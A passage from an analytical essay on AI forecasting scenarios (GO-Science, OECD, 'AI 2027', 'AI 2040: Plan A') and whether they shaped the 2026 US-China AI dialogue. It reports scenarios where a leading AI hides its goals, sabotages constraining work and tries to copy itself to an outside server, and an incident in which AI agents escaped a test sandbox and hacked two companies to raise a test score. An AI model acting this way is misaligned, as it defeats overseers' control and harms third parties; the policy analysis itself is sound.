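This episode comes much closer than the earlier cases to meeting the test for documented influence, because it has a specific decision, a known prior intention and a plausible chain of contact, all within a few days. But the influence came from a model and a lobbying campaign. Platformer attributes the administration's change of mind to Mythos and mentions no scenario report. An official who had read "AI 2027", in which officials first take notice of a new model because of its use in hacking, might have grasped the importance of Mythos sooner. That effect would be real but hard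 to detect, because the official would remember the model rather than the scenario.

Fortune also relayed reports that opponents of the order had tried to persuade members of Vance's staff to raise their concerns with Trump. So a year after telling Douthat that he did not know whether America could pause, Vance had a much smaller restraint to consider, one that did not require China's consent. Any advice he gave Trump about it would be better evidence of how he weighs such warnings than the interview in Rome.

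## Scenarios that governments and international bodies write themselves

American officials in 2025 and 2026 were mostly reacting to forecasts by companies, researchers and bloggers, but British civil servants had been writing their own AI scenarios since 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and an international group of AI experts have since done related work. Governments commissioned these documents or helped prepare them, so they are a good place to look for scenarios that changed a decision.

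### How GO-Science built its first set

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), by Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five possible futures for the most capable AI systems. It was an annex to *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that the technology department, DSIT, wrote for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed to the scenarios. They worked fast, and in a companion paper on risks GO-Science thanked its experts for helping "often with unreasonable deadlines".

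The team first listed 27 questions about AI's future that were important and hard to answer, such as whether systems would improve themselves and how much conflict there would be in the world. It grouped these into five "critical uncertainties": capability, ownership and access, safety, extent of use, and geopolitics. For each one, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For geopolitics, countries either share resources and align their regulations or withhold resources and regulate in different directions.

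Five axes with two possible outcomes each give 32 combinations. To reduce the number, the team checked all 40 pairs of outcomes from different axes and ruled out those that could not sensibly occur together. Each pair it ruled out eliminated eight of the 32 combinations. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. Because they did not vote on likelihood, the final five are not a sample of probable outcomes.

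The team wrote the stories only after that. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", powerful but erratic open-source models cause accidents and help criminals. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", technology companies automate jobs with narrower systems and the public turns against them. In "AI 'Wild West'", many different actors, including authoritarian states, control a wide range of moderately capable systems. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", one system is so general that nobody can evaluate it fully. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than investors had hoped.

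GO-Science included no new action by the British government in any of the five scenarios, so that officials could add a policy and see what difference it made. It also deliberately excluded largely favorable futures. It then commissioned a study of how the public reacted to the scenarios. Participants put safety ahead of capability and found risks easier to imagine than benefits. These findings are hard to interpret because every scenario they saw was designed to be difficult.

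### The 2026 revision

In June 2026, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* replaced the first set. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that studies and tests advanced models, helped write it. Thirteen departments and agencies, including the Treasury, the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence, joined the workshops. It adds a sixth uncertainty, job displacement, and a more hopeful scenario, "Augmented Growth". Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

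| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability scores are relative to AI in 2026. A score of 1 still means a substantial improvement, so AI keeps getting better even in "Slow Burn". In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029.

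GO-Science does not estimate how likely each scenario is. It argues that deep uncertainty differs from risk because nobody can resolve it by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. But one of its key findings is that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated toward 2030", while in "Open Frontier" many companies and countries compete at the top. This implies that GO-Science considers "Open Frontier" less likely than some of the other scenarios, though it does not say how much less.

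### What officials do with the scenarios

In the main exercise, a stress test, officials consider a proposed policy in each scenario and ask what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change now. Suppose the government is considering a rule that developers must submit their most capable models to British testers before release. In "Transformation Economy", two American companies supply most users, so the testers know which companies to deal with, though Britain has little leverage over either. In "Open Frontier", anyone can download a model that passed the test and remove its safeguards. In "Take-Off", a partnership between the American government and its leading companies controls the best systems, and Britain gets limited access months late. The leading system also hides its real goals, so passing the test proves little. The exercise doesn't settle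 whether to adopt the rule, but it shows that the rule would need a companion policy for modified models and some agreement with Washington.

Departments can also work backward from a future they want, or test a plan against shocks. GO-Science's examples include a safety check that fails because nobody can evaluate a general system across all its uses, and big technology companies losing their place at the frontier.

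The Department of Health and Social Care is the best-documented user of these scenarios. Its officials extended three of them, "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", further into the future, and interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry about whether the results were credible. They then compared how the three scenarios would affect patients, staff and the care system.

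They dropped both scenarios in which progress slows because they treated advanced AI as a given. That may have been sensible, but for planning purposes it gave those futures a probability of about zero. When a set of scenarios is published without estimates of how likely each one is, each department has to make its own, and departments may reach different estimates without noticing.

This work reaches the third of the four levels of engagement, use in deliberation, which is more than anyone has shown for "AI 2027" in Washington. The evidence does not show that it influenced policy. GO-Science reports that departments across government have used its scenarios to stress-test policies, but it names no policy that changed as a result, and its account of the health department's exercise describes the method but not the conclusions.

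### The OECD's four speeds

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures had already explored desirable and undesirable futures, according to a summary of a 2024 meeting (OECD, 2024). In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) asked more narrowly how capable AI will be by 2030. They interviewed nine experts, had the Expert Group review the draft, and thanked nine national delegations for their input, including those of Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom.

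The four scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses. Each is illustrated by the length of task that AI could complete in at least half of attempts, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For software tasks, that length had been doubling about every seven months.

| Scenario | What happens to task length | Software task by mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
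| Progress Stalls | Levels off at twice the current length | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | Doubles at the current rate | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

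Small differences in the assumptions compound quickly. If the first doubling takes seven months, the fifth takes about 20 months in the slowing scenario and less than five in the accelerating one. The doubling times in the accelerating scenario (7 months, 6.3, 5.67 and so on) add up to 70 months, so task length would become infinite in under six years. The accelerating assumption is therefore usable as a sketch of the period to 2030 but not much beyond.

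Hobbs and colleagues attach no probabilities either, and they conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four. They report that the experts expected performance in line with the two middle scenarios. Some experts also thought AI could plausibly reach superintelligence by 2030, while others doubted that it would match people even over decades. Superintelligence appears in the paper as a variant of "Progress Accelerates". Sacks dismissed the idea as a doomer narrative in 2025, and six months later an OECD paper advised governments to consider it as one possibility. The paper carries a notice that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

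### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) soon brought the OECD's scenarios to a wider audience. World leaders at the Bletchley summit had asked for a shared assessment of the evidence on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, chairs the project, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. More than 30 countries and international organizations, including China but not the United States, nominated members of its advisory panel.

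Bengio writes in the foreword that the team added more specific scenarios and forecasts to this edition to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. The scenarios came from the OECD and the forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies expert predictions. Combining them is useful in principle, because a forecast can indicate how seriously to take a scenario. Bengio and colleagues write in their summary that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI begins to speed up AI research.

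It is hard to trace any government decision to this report, partly by design. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report makes no policy recommendations, so there are no proposals to look for in later laws. Its influence on other documents is easier to see, since GO-Science cites both this report and the OECD paper.

The three documents also share contributors. Bengio was one of the nine experts the OECD interviewed. Another of the nine worked at AISI, which helped to write the British scenarios and supplies part of the international report's secretariat. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's main author, is one of GO-Science's outside advisers. So the documents' agreement that slower, steady and accelerating progress are all plausible is not three independent findings. The overlap extends to the independent forecasters, since Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", informally reviewed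 the international report.

### "Take-Off" and "AI 2027"

GO-Science's "Take-Off" is the official scenario closest to "AI 2027". In both, automated research causes rapid progress, China has brought its AI companies under state control, and the leading American system has acquired hidden goals in training and sabotages work that could constrain it. Both also include a leaked memo about the system's behavior.

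The evidence that the British team borrowed from the American one is weak. GO-Science does not list "AI 2027" among its references. The 2023 set already had two scenarios about advanced systems that people could not fully evaluate or predict, and GO-Science explains that it merged them to make "Take-Off". The safety score fell from 4 out of 5 in the earlier "Knife's Edge" to 1 in "Take-Off", which is a large move toward the plot of "AI 2027", but by 2026 the team could also draw on several published experiments in which AI models had deceived people.

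The two documents use the memo differently. In "Take-Off", it suggests that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but people dismiss the concern because of the race with China, and the account moves on. In "AI 2027", the memo sets off a political crisis and leads to the committee's vote on whether to keep using the system. An official who reads this longer version can ask who would sit on such a committee, what tests its members would want, and whether allies would be told. "Take-Off" mostly describes the world in 2030 and gives much less detail about the decisions that led there.

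An official who prepared only for "AI 2027" would have no plan for a decade of slow AI progress in which cheap open models make cybercrime more common, or for one in which AI works as intended but half of the workers it displaces can't find new jobs. The scenarios from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) cover both cases. GO-Science's workshops included people responsible for schools, prisons and energy, and its scenarios give far more attention to employment and public services than "AI 2027" does.

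Individuals are also less accountable for the official scenarios. Kokotajlo and Lifland published dates under their own names, so critics could object when the dates moved. GO-Science names its project team and outside advisers, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economist Diane Coyle, but says the contents do not necessarily reflect the advisers' views. Nobody's forecasting record will suffer if events resemble none of the five scenarios. Civil servants may nevertheless find the official version easier to use, because they can cite a document from the Chief Scientific Adviser's office in a policy paper without defending the views of a Californian nonprofit.

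### Are official scenarios too vague?

Critics of official foresight can fairly object that the British scenarios cannot be proved wrong. GO-Science says the real future will include elements of each and could move from one to another, a description that fits almost any outcome.

A government also has to consider how other states will read its scenarios, which makes them vaguer. In "AI 2027", China and the United States move forces around Taiwan. GO-Science notes in an annex that Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced chips, but in "Take-Off" it mentions only uncertainty about "regional security dynamics in strategically sensitive areas". As a result, British officials get the least detail about the crisis that would probably matter most to them.

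Advice from a broad set of scenarios can also be bland. In 2023, GO-Science identified three "low regret" areas, where action would help in every scenario: reducing bias in AI models, improving AI skills, and strengthening international collaboration. Few people would object to any of these, but they are little help to a minister deciding whether to spend heavily on something that would help in only one or two scenarios, such as protecting data centers from foreign spies. GO-Science answers that the scenarios are deliberately broad and that each department should write its own detailed version, as the health department did.

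The charge is less fair to individual scenarios, some of which contain checkable claims. In "Slow Burn", a market correction hits AI companies in 2028, and in "Transformation Economy", freely downloadable models lag the best ones by about 18 months. The OECD's scenarios are more precise, and one is already wrong on one measure. In "Progress Stalls", AI in mid-2030 can complete four-hour software tasks half the time. By February 2026, when the OECD published the paper, the figure was already 12 hours, according to measurements by the research group METR, quoted by GO-Science. The paper used information up to October 2025.

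Putting numbers in a scenario is useful because planners can now see that the OECD's lowest path for software is out of date. However, the failure of "Progress Stalls" shows almost nothing about the OECD's judgement, and its success wouldn't have either, because the OECD never said how likely the scenario was.

### Work in other countries

Two independent European organizations have published sets of scenarios that resemble the official ones, though neither set is a statement by the European Union or a national government. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, written for policymakers by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has five scenarios that vary mainly in whether AI research is automated quickly and whether one actor dominates. Each scenario has two endings, which keeps some of the branching story of "AI 2027" while the set covers a wider range of futures. In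 Germany, appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* has three projections that differ only in the speed of progress. The institute looks just 36 months ahead because it thinks longer projections are too uncertain to help with decisions, and it recommends revisiting the assumptions every year. Like the British and OECD teams, it assigns no probabilities.

Governments elsewhere have contributed to scenarios mainly through international bodies. Delegations from nine countries commented on the OECD's scenarios, and China nominated a member of the panel that advised on the international report. A Chinese nominee and British officials therefore had a common text about where AI might go by 2030, though it did not commit either government to anything.

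None of the British scenarios includes a US-China agreement to slow AI development. The highest score for global cooperation on GO-Science's scale describes a world where nations agree on shared standards but still compete strategically and militarize AI. "Augmented Growth" has that score, but its standards come from allies, and compliance is partial and hard to verify. GO-Science lists universal support for safety standards among the shocks it does not expect. A verified slowdown of the kind "AI 2040: Plan A" recommends is therefore outside the range of futures British departments have been asked to plan for.

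## The proposed US-China deal and the talks of 2026

"AI 2040: Plan A", which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, describes the kind of agreement that the British scenarios leave out. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Eleven weeks after it was published, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks about AI. The plan probably did not prompt this agreement, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May that their governments would talk, and the September agreement has little in common with the plan.

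### What Plan A would require

Thomas Larsen led the work on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, with Kokotajlo and four others. *AI 2040* describes its plan as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but it does predict what would follow if governments adopted the plan. A deal that went ahead and had quite different effects would therefore count against those predictions, while Washington's failure to adopt the plan would not.

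In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo listed, in order of importance, the problems the plan is meant to solve: people losing control of AI, a few people gaining enormous power through it, a third world war, lost jobs, and terrorists with bioweapons. In the scenario, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. AI then dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner makes a deal with Beijing. Other countries that have major AI programs or help make chips eventually join. Each government regulates its own companies and can check what the others are doing.

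Checking would start with governments directing all newly made AI chips to registered data centers of two types. In training centers, where companies do research and build new models, inspectors from the United States, China and perhaps Singapore or Switzerland would make sure that the companies logged and published everything they did. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies could keep only the model weights secret. In the other centers, which answer customers' queries, conversations would stay private, but builders would limit the bandwidth between chips to make training a model there extremely inefficient.

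Publication is meant to let outside scientists see how a company trained a model and argue about whether it was safe, and to let governments see who is breaking the rules. It is also meant to let rival companies copy the leaders' methods and catch up, so that no single company or country has a monopoly. Aschenbrenner had argued in "Situational Awareness" that the state should take charge of AI research largely to keep it out of Chinese hands, whereas Plan A would have American companies publish that research for everyone to read, including China.

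#### Why the plan includes kill switches

A long slowdown creates its own danger, because the world would keep building data centers while it lasted. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times faster, so a hundred times as much would make it nine or ten times faster. At that rate, if the deal collapsed after computing power had grown a hundredfold, getting from automated AI research to superintelligence would take five or six weeks instead of the year it might have taken in 2029. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, called the extra computing power "dry tinder", a phrase he borrowed from the researcher Tom Davidson.

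The proposed remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction," in which both governments would hold kill switches for the data centers built under the deal. If the deal broke down, either government could destroy those data centers, returning the world to roughly the computing power it had when the deal began. Kokotajlo thinks this would be less likely to cause a war than missile strikes on the data centers, which frightened governments might otherwise launch.

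He concedes that someone might sabotage the switches. As a cruder alternative, he suggests that America build its data centers in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada. In a conflict, each country could then easily seize the other's data centers, and the owners would destroy them before that happened. He thinks Plan A could go ahead without any of this, but at greater risk.

A president seems unlikely to ask the Senate to approve giving China an off switch for American data centers. In the scenario, much of the economy would depend on data centers by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo expects this dependence to deter both sides from using the switches in peacetime, because each would lose its own data centers in return and the economy would crash. But it would also make a false alarm or a successful hack far more damaging.

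#### Life during the slowdown

Change would still be fast under the slowdown. According to Rodriguez and Cox, AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and the countries pause there. They limit economic growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work, and a citizens' dividend supports the rest. If researchers still don't know how to give AI the goals they intend, the pause can continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, but he recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

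### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project wrote this as a story because it believes most AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. It calls this test scenario scrutiny. *AI 2040* suggests that people rarely apply it because they have little incentive to. Those who test their own policy may find embarrassing problems, while testing a rival's takes a lot of work for little rhetorical gain.

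The kill switches show why writing a scenario is useful. The writer has to consider what happens to ten years' worth of new chips if the agreement ends, a question that someone who simply recommended "a verified slowdown" might never ask. Officials could use the same technique on a much smaller proposal.

But *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) contains both the plan and the story that tests it, and the story assumes that the government follows the plan's recommendations. The story can therefore reveal problems in carrying out the deal much more easily than reasons why nobody would sign it. Csaba Tóth, a reader commenting under the launch post, pointed out that *AI 2040* does not consider a simple government takeover of the AI companies. Tóth thought the omission was serious because a politician campaigning against unpopular companies might find a takeover easier to sell than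 a treaty. A takeover is also roughly what Aschenbrenner predicted.

Kokotajlo would like governments to go further and play war games in which someone is assigned to break the plan. He gave Lawfare the example of Japan's preparations for the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one game, the officer playing the Americans had their fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they believed the Americans did not know the Japanese were coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle in much the same way as in the game. A government could likewise ignore a flaw revealed by an AI exercise.

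### The alternatives and their odds

In the scenario, the candidates of 2028 argue over five plans, which Kokotajlo summarized for Lawfare.

| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races ahead as fast as possible, which is the default | No |
| C | Slows down by a few months for safety but keeps its lead | No |
| B | Slows down a little and holds China back by force or pressure | No |
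| A | Slows down for about a decade, with inspections and published research | Yes |
| S | Shuts down the development of more advanced AI | Yes |

Plan C depends on the size of the American lead, which Kokotajlo put at about six months. A country that wants to stay ahead can use only part of that lead for safety. Plan B covers actions ranging from very strict export controls to cyber sabotage and military strikes. These are not the only options. For example, the United States could slow down by itself and hope that China followed.

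Frazier said in the interview that Kokotajlo had changed his odds after OpenAI's security incident in July. Kokotajlo raised Plan A, the deal he recommends, from 15% to 18% and lowered Plan D, an unrestrained race, from 30% to 20%. The other seven percentage points went to the remaining possibilities, which include fighting China and shutting AI development down.

These figures are fairly rough forecasts. In late July, according to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5–20%. Deciding whether a real agreement was enough like Plan A to count would take some care.

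### Richard Ngo's objection to the race

The AI Futures Project paid Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, to criticize drafts of the scenario, and some of his objections remain in the final version. His main complaint is that the project reinforces the idea of a race with China. Nobody wins by being first to build a system that nobody can control, though the word "race" implies otherwise. Ngo also expects AI to cause serious political trouble inside both countries well before superintelligence arrives. He expects America's political parties to fear each other's use of AI and China's leadership to put stability first, so both governments might become cautious for their own reasons. Ngo thinks a report that assumes they will race could help cause the race, because it makes restraint look naive.

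Kokotajlo replied in the Lawfare interview that he and his colleagues write about a race because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms. They wanted to start from what these readers already thought and show them a way out. He then said of Ngo's view, "maybe he's right about that."

Kokotajlo said he might regret that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He gave Rodriguez and Cox another reason for this: Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing America down would slow China down too.

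If he is right, the usual argument against a pause, which Vance made to Douthat in 2025, becomes much weaker. Vance said that China might carry on if America stopped, but a follower that learns from the leader's models cannot keep up the same speed once the leader stops. Asia Times (2026) reported an allegation that Chinese companies trained their models partly on the outputs of Western ones, which gives this some support. It is unclear how long the effect would last, since Chinese companies could develop more methods of their own.

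Ngo's objection is a claim about influence, so it needs the same kind of evidence as a claim that a report did some good. Officials were talking about a race with China long before Plan A appeared, so Plan A did not give them the idea. It may have reinforced the idea, but that would be hard to show. Ngo also complains that readers cannot tell which parts of the scenario Plan A recommends and which it includes for realism. In the scenario, people hand over control of the world to AIs in 2040. An official who borrowed from the plan would need to know whether Plan A considers this desirable or merely the best achievable outcome.

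### Is a verified slowdown realistic?

Many people who take the danger seriously still doubt that either government would sign such a deal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the 2026 talks, said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both have also proclaimed AI's value for global competition.

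Kokotajlo largely agrees about the politics. He told Axios that a good policy was worth recommending even to an audience that was "probably not going to listen". He answers Bessent's objection with inspections, which would show whether China had stopped.

The proposal's estimates, as Rodriguez and Cox summarize them, are encouraging. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that governments could declare to each other. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. A secret project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared ones. However, Kokotajlo also urges engineers to build and test the verification devices, so the equipment would not be ready if a president wanted to sign a deal now.

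Kokotajlo cites the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War as an example of rivals cooperating without trust. Their staffs coordinated constantly while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because both countries were fighting an enemy that everybody could see, whereas experts still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

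The timing is also awkward, because the deal comes in 2029 and Kokotajlo's own median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. By his estimate, the deal in the story is more likely than not to come after the event it is supposed to prevent. The authors acknowledge that they are unsure how much time remains, and say they would like something like Plan A soon. That would require persuading the Trump administration, which was not necessary in the story.

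### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments had already recognized the need for official talks on AI in November 2023 and held the first in Geneva six months later, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and that both sides wanted to continue. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration.

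On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do, and the administration began to take a closer interest in new models. Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May. Five days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to gov.cn. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development. "AI 2040: Plan A" came out on 9 July.

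On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories said that no company could slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, and that Altman had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

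Reuters reported the planned US-China talks on the same day that OpenAI disclosed the incident. Trump confirmed the talks two days later and said he had discussed AI with Xi in May, according to Asia Times. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that by early September the two governments were preparing for the first official talks devoted entirely to AI since Trump returned to office.

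That month more warnings came from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios reported these statements together with Bessent's refusal to pause. Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown, and Altman also scaled back OpenAI's development, according to ABC News.

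Xi arrived in Washington for a three-day summit in the last week of September and said in his opening remarks that AI must always be "under human control". According to a fact sheet the White House published late on Friday 25 September, the two governments would create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government confirmed the channel. Analysts saw no major breakthroughs but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

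Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They held hands and hugged briefly but did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. The agreement is broader than the Lima statement, which covered nuclear weapons, but the public knows of it from a cabinet member's television interview, whereas two presidents affirmed the Lima statement.

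### President Trump's change of tone

On 14 September, ten days before the summit, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November, according to Reuters, he said, "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. The two remarks make it look as if he changed his mind.

Trump's other statements changed much less. In July he called AI "probably the biggest thing anybody's ever seen" and said that whoever won the race would probably win overall. In September he told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins." In Shenzhen he rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He may have come to accept that AI needs some limits, but how many he would accept still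 depended on China's progress.

Trump agreed to the talks in May and called the danger a hoax in September. Less than two weeks later, his government announced the dialogue. So he did not have to believe in the catastrophe that "AI 2027" describes to negotiate with China. A president can want a hotline for more ordinary reasons, such as the risk of a cyberattack that each side might blame on the other.

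### Did the scenarios help cause the talks?

Neither Plan A nor the July incident can have caused the decision to hold talks, because the two leaders had made it by 19 May, seven weeks before Plan A appeared. But both came early enough to affect what the governments discussed in September. "AI 2027" had been available for more than a year, and Vance had read it, so it could in principle have played a part at any stage.

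Showing that a scenario report influenced the talks would require a citation in an official document, a briefing that used the scenario, an account from a negotiator or staff member, or a proposal that could only have come from one of the reports. Neither Berkowitz's summary of the White House fact sheet nor a long Asia Times article about why Washington wanted the talks mentions a scenario report.

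The closest thing to evidence of a briefing is the AI Futures Project's statement that discussions with policymakers and national security experts informed Plan A. The statement is evidence that officials influenced the report, though officials may also have taken ideas from these discussions. Accounts by negotiators would be better evidence than any of this.

The two governments now hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and the White House says the two sides agreed to use it for the technology in general. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project use the word only for a kind of AI that does not yet exist. Companies also use it on their websites, so the dialogue's name is weak evidence that the governments borrowed the idea from the project.

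Published research, foreign inspectors and kill switches would identify Plan A as a source, but none of them appears in the reported agreement. The incident channel resembles other proposals much more closely. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren, recommended a standing dialogue on AI risks and incidents, modelled on an arrangement that the two countries' armed forces use to discuss safety at sea. It was published in the same month as the summit, so it was probably not the source of the idea. In the week of the summit, OpenAI called for secure channels of communication between governments, but Bessent had already been working on the incident channel at meetings the previous weekend.

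Unofficial talks between experts are another possible source. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have led discussions on AI in national security for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), one participant, Edelman, described the setting as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Because these talks began long before any of the scenario reports and involved people from both countries, they are a more likely source of a specific diplomatic idea than the reports, though this doesn't prove that the idea came from them.

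#### Other explanations

Incidents explain the timing better than the scenarios do. Mythos came five weeks before the Beijing meeting and, according to Axios, prompted the administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. The hacking of Hugging Face came two months before the governments agreed on a channel for incidents, a measure one would expect them to want after such an event. The timing doesn't prove that negotiators had either episode in mind, but officials could verify the harm or danger in both for themselves.

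Altman also said publicly that he had discussed slowing down with White House officials. His motives are open to question. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote on X that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for mandatory audits. Still, the evidence that Altman raised a slowdown with the administration in the summer of 2026 is much stronger than the evidence that Kokotajlo did.

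Public opinion probably mattered as well. Concerns about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the summit agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, thought Trump was being friendly to China to help Republicans in the midterm elections. Asia Times reported that other Chinese commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. These explanations are compatible with one another.

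Scenario reports could have influenced the talks through public opinion. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people read "AI 2027". Some of those readers may work at the companies whose employees signed the petition, and having read the story the year before could have affected how they understood the July incident. This is the most plausible route for the reports' influence, and the hardest to test. A survey of the signatories might help, if the researchers named no report until the signatories had said what changed their minds. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the petition encouraged him and noted that it came after "AI 2040" was published, but he did not claim credit for it.

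The United States and China would very likely have resumed AI talks even if "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027" had never been written. They had already held talks in Geneva in May 2024, a few weeks before "Situational Awareness" was published and almost a year before "AI 2027". By 2026, AI models were far more capable and had caused real security incidents.

### What the governments agreed and what Plan A asks for

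Plan A's first aim is to buy time, but nothing in the reported agreements limits the speed of AI research. Its second aim is to make that research public. The incident channel might occasionally lead one government to tell the other about a dangerous failure, but this would reveal far less than inspectors inside a data center would. Plan A also requires both countries to be able to undo the build-up of computing power if the deal fails, and they have announced no such arrangement.

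American policy has moved away from spreading AI more widely. Washington imposed new restrictions on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Kokotajlo considers very strict export controls a moderate version of Plan B, in which America holds China back against its will. By the end of November, then, the United States was talking to China about shared dangers while trying to slow it down.

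The two approaches can coexist for a while, as they did during the Cold War. But a verified slowdown requires chip-making countries to track chips together, and China has less reason to help track chips it is not allowed to buy. Chen Xia expected Washington to refuse any compromise on export controls, which he said were among the issues China truly cared about.

The dialogue resembles Plan A most in its form. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he imagines hundreds of officials in each government talking to each other constantly, much as the Allied staffs did during the war, rather than leaders signing a treaty and going home. A regular meeting and an emergency line could grow into something like that, but the two governments would first have to agree on what the line is for. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each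 side would have to tell the other.

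## How accurate the forecasts have been

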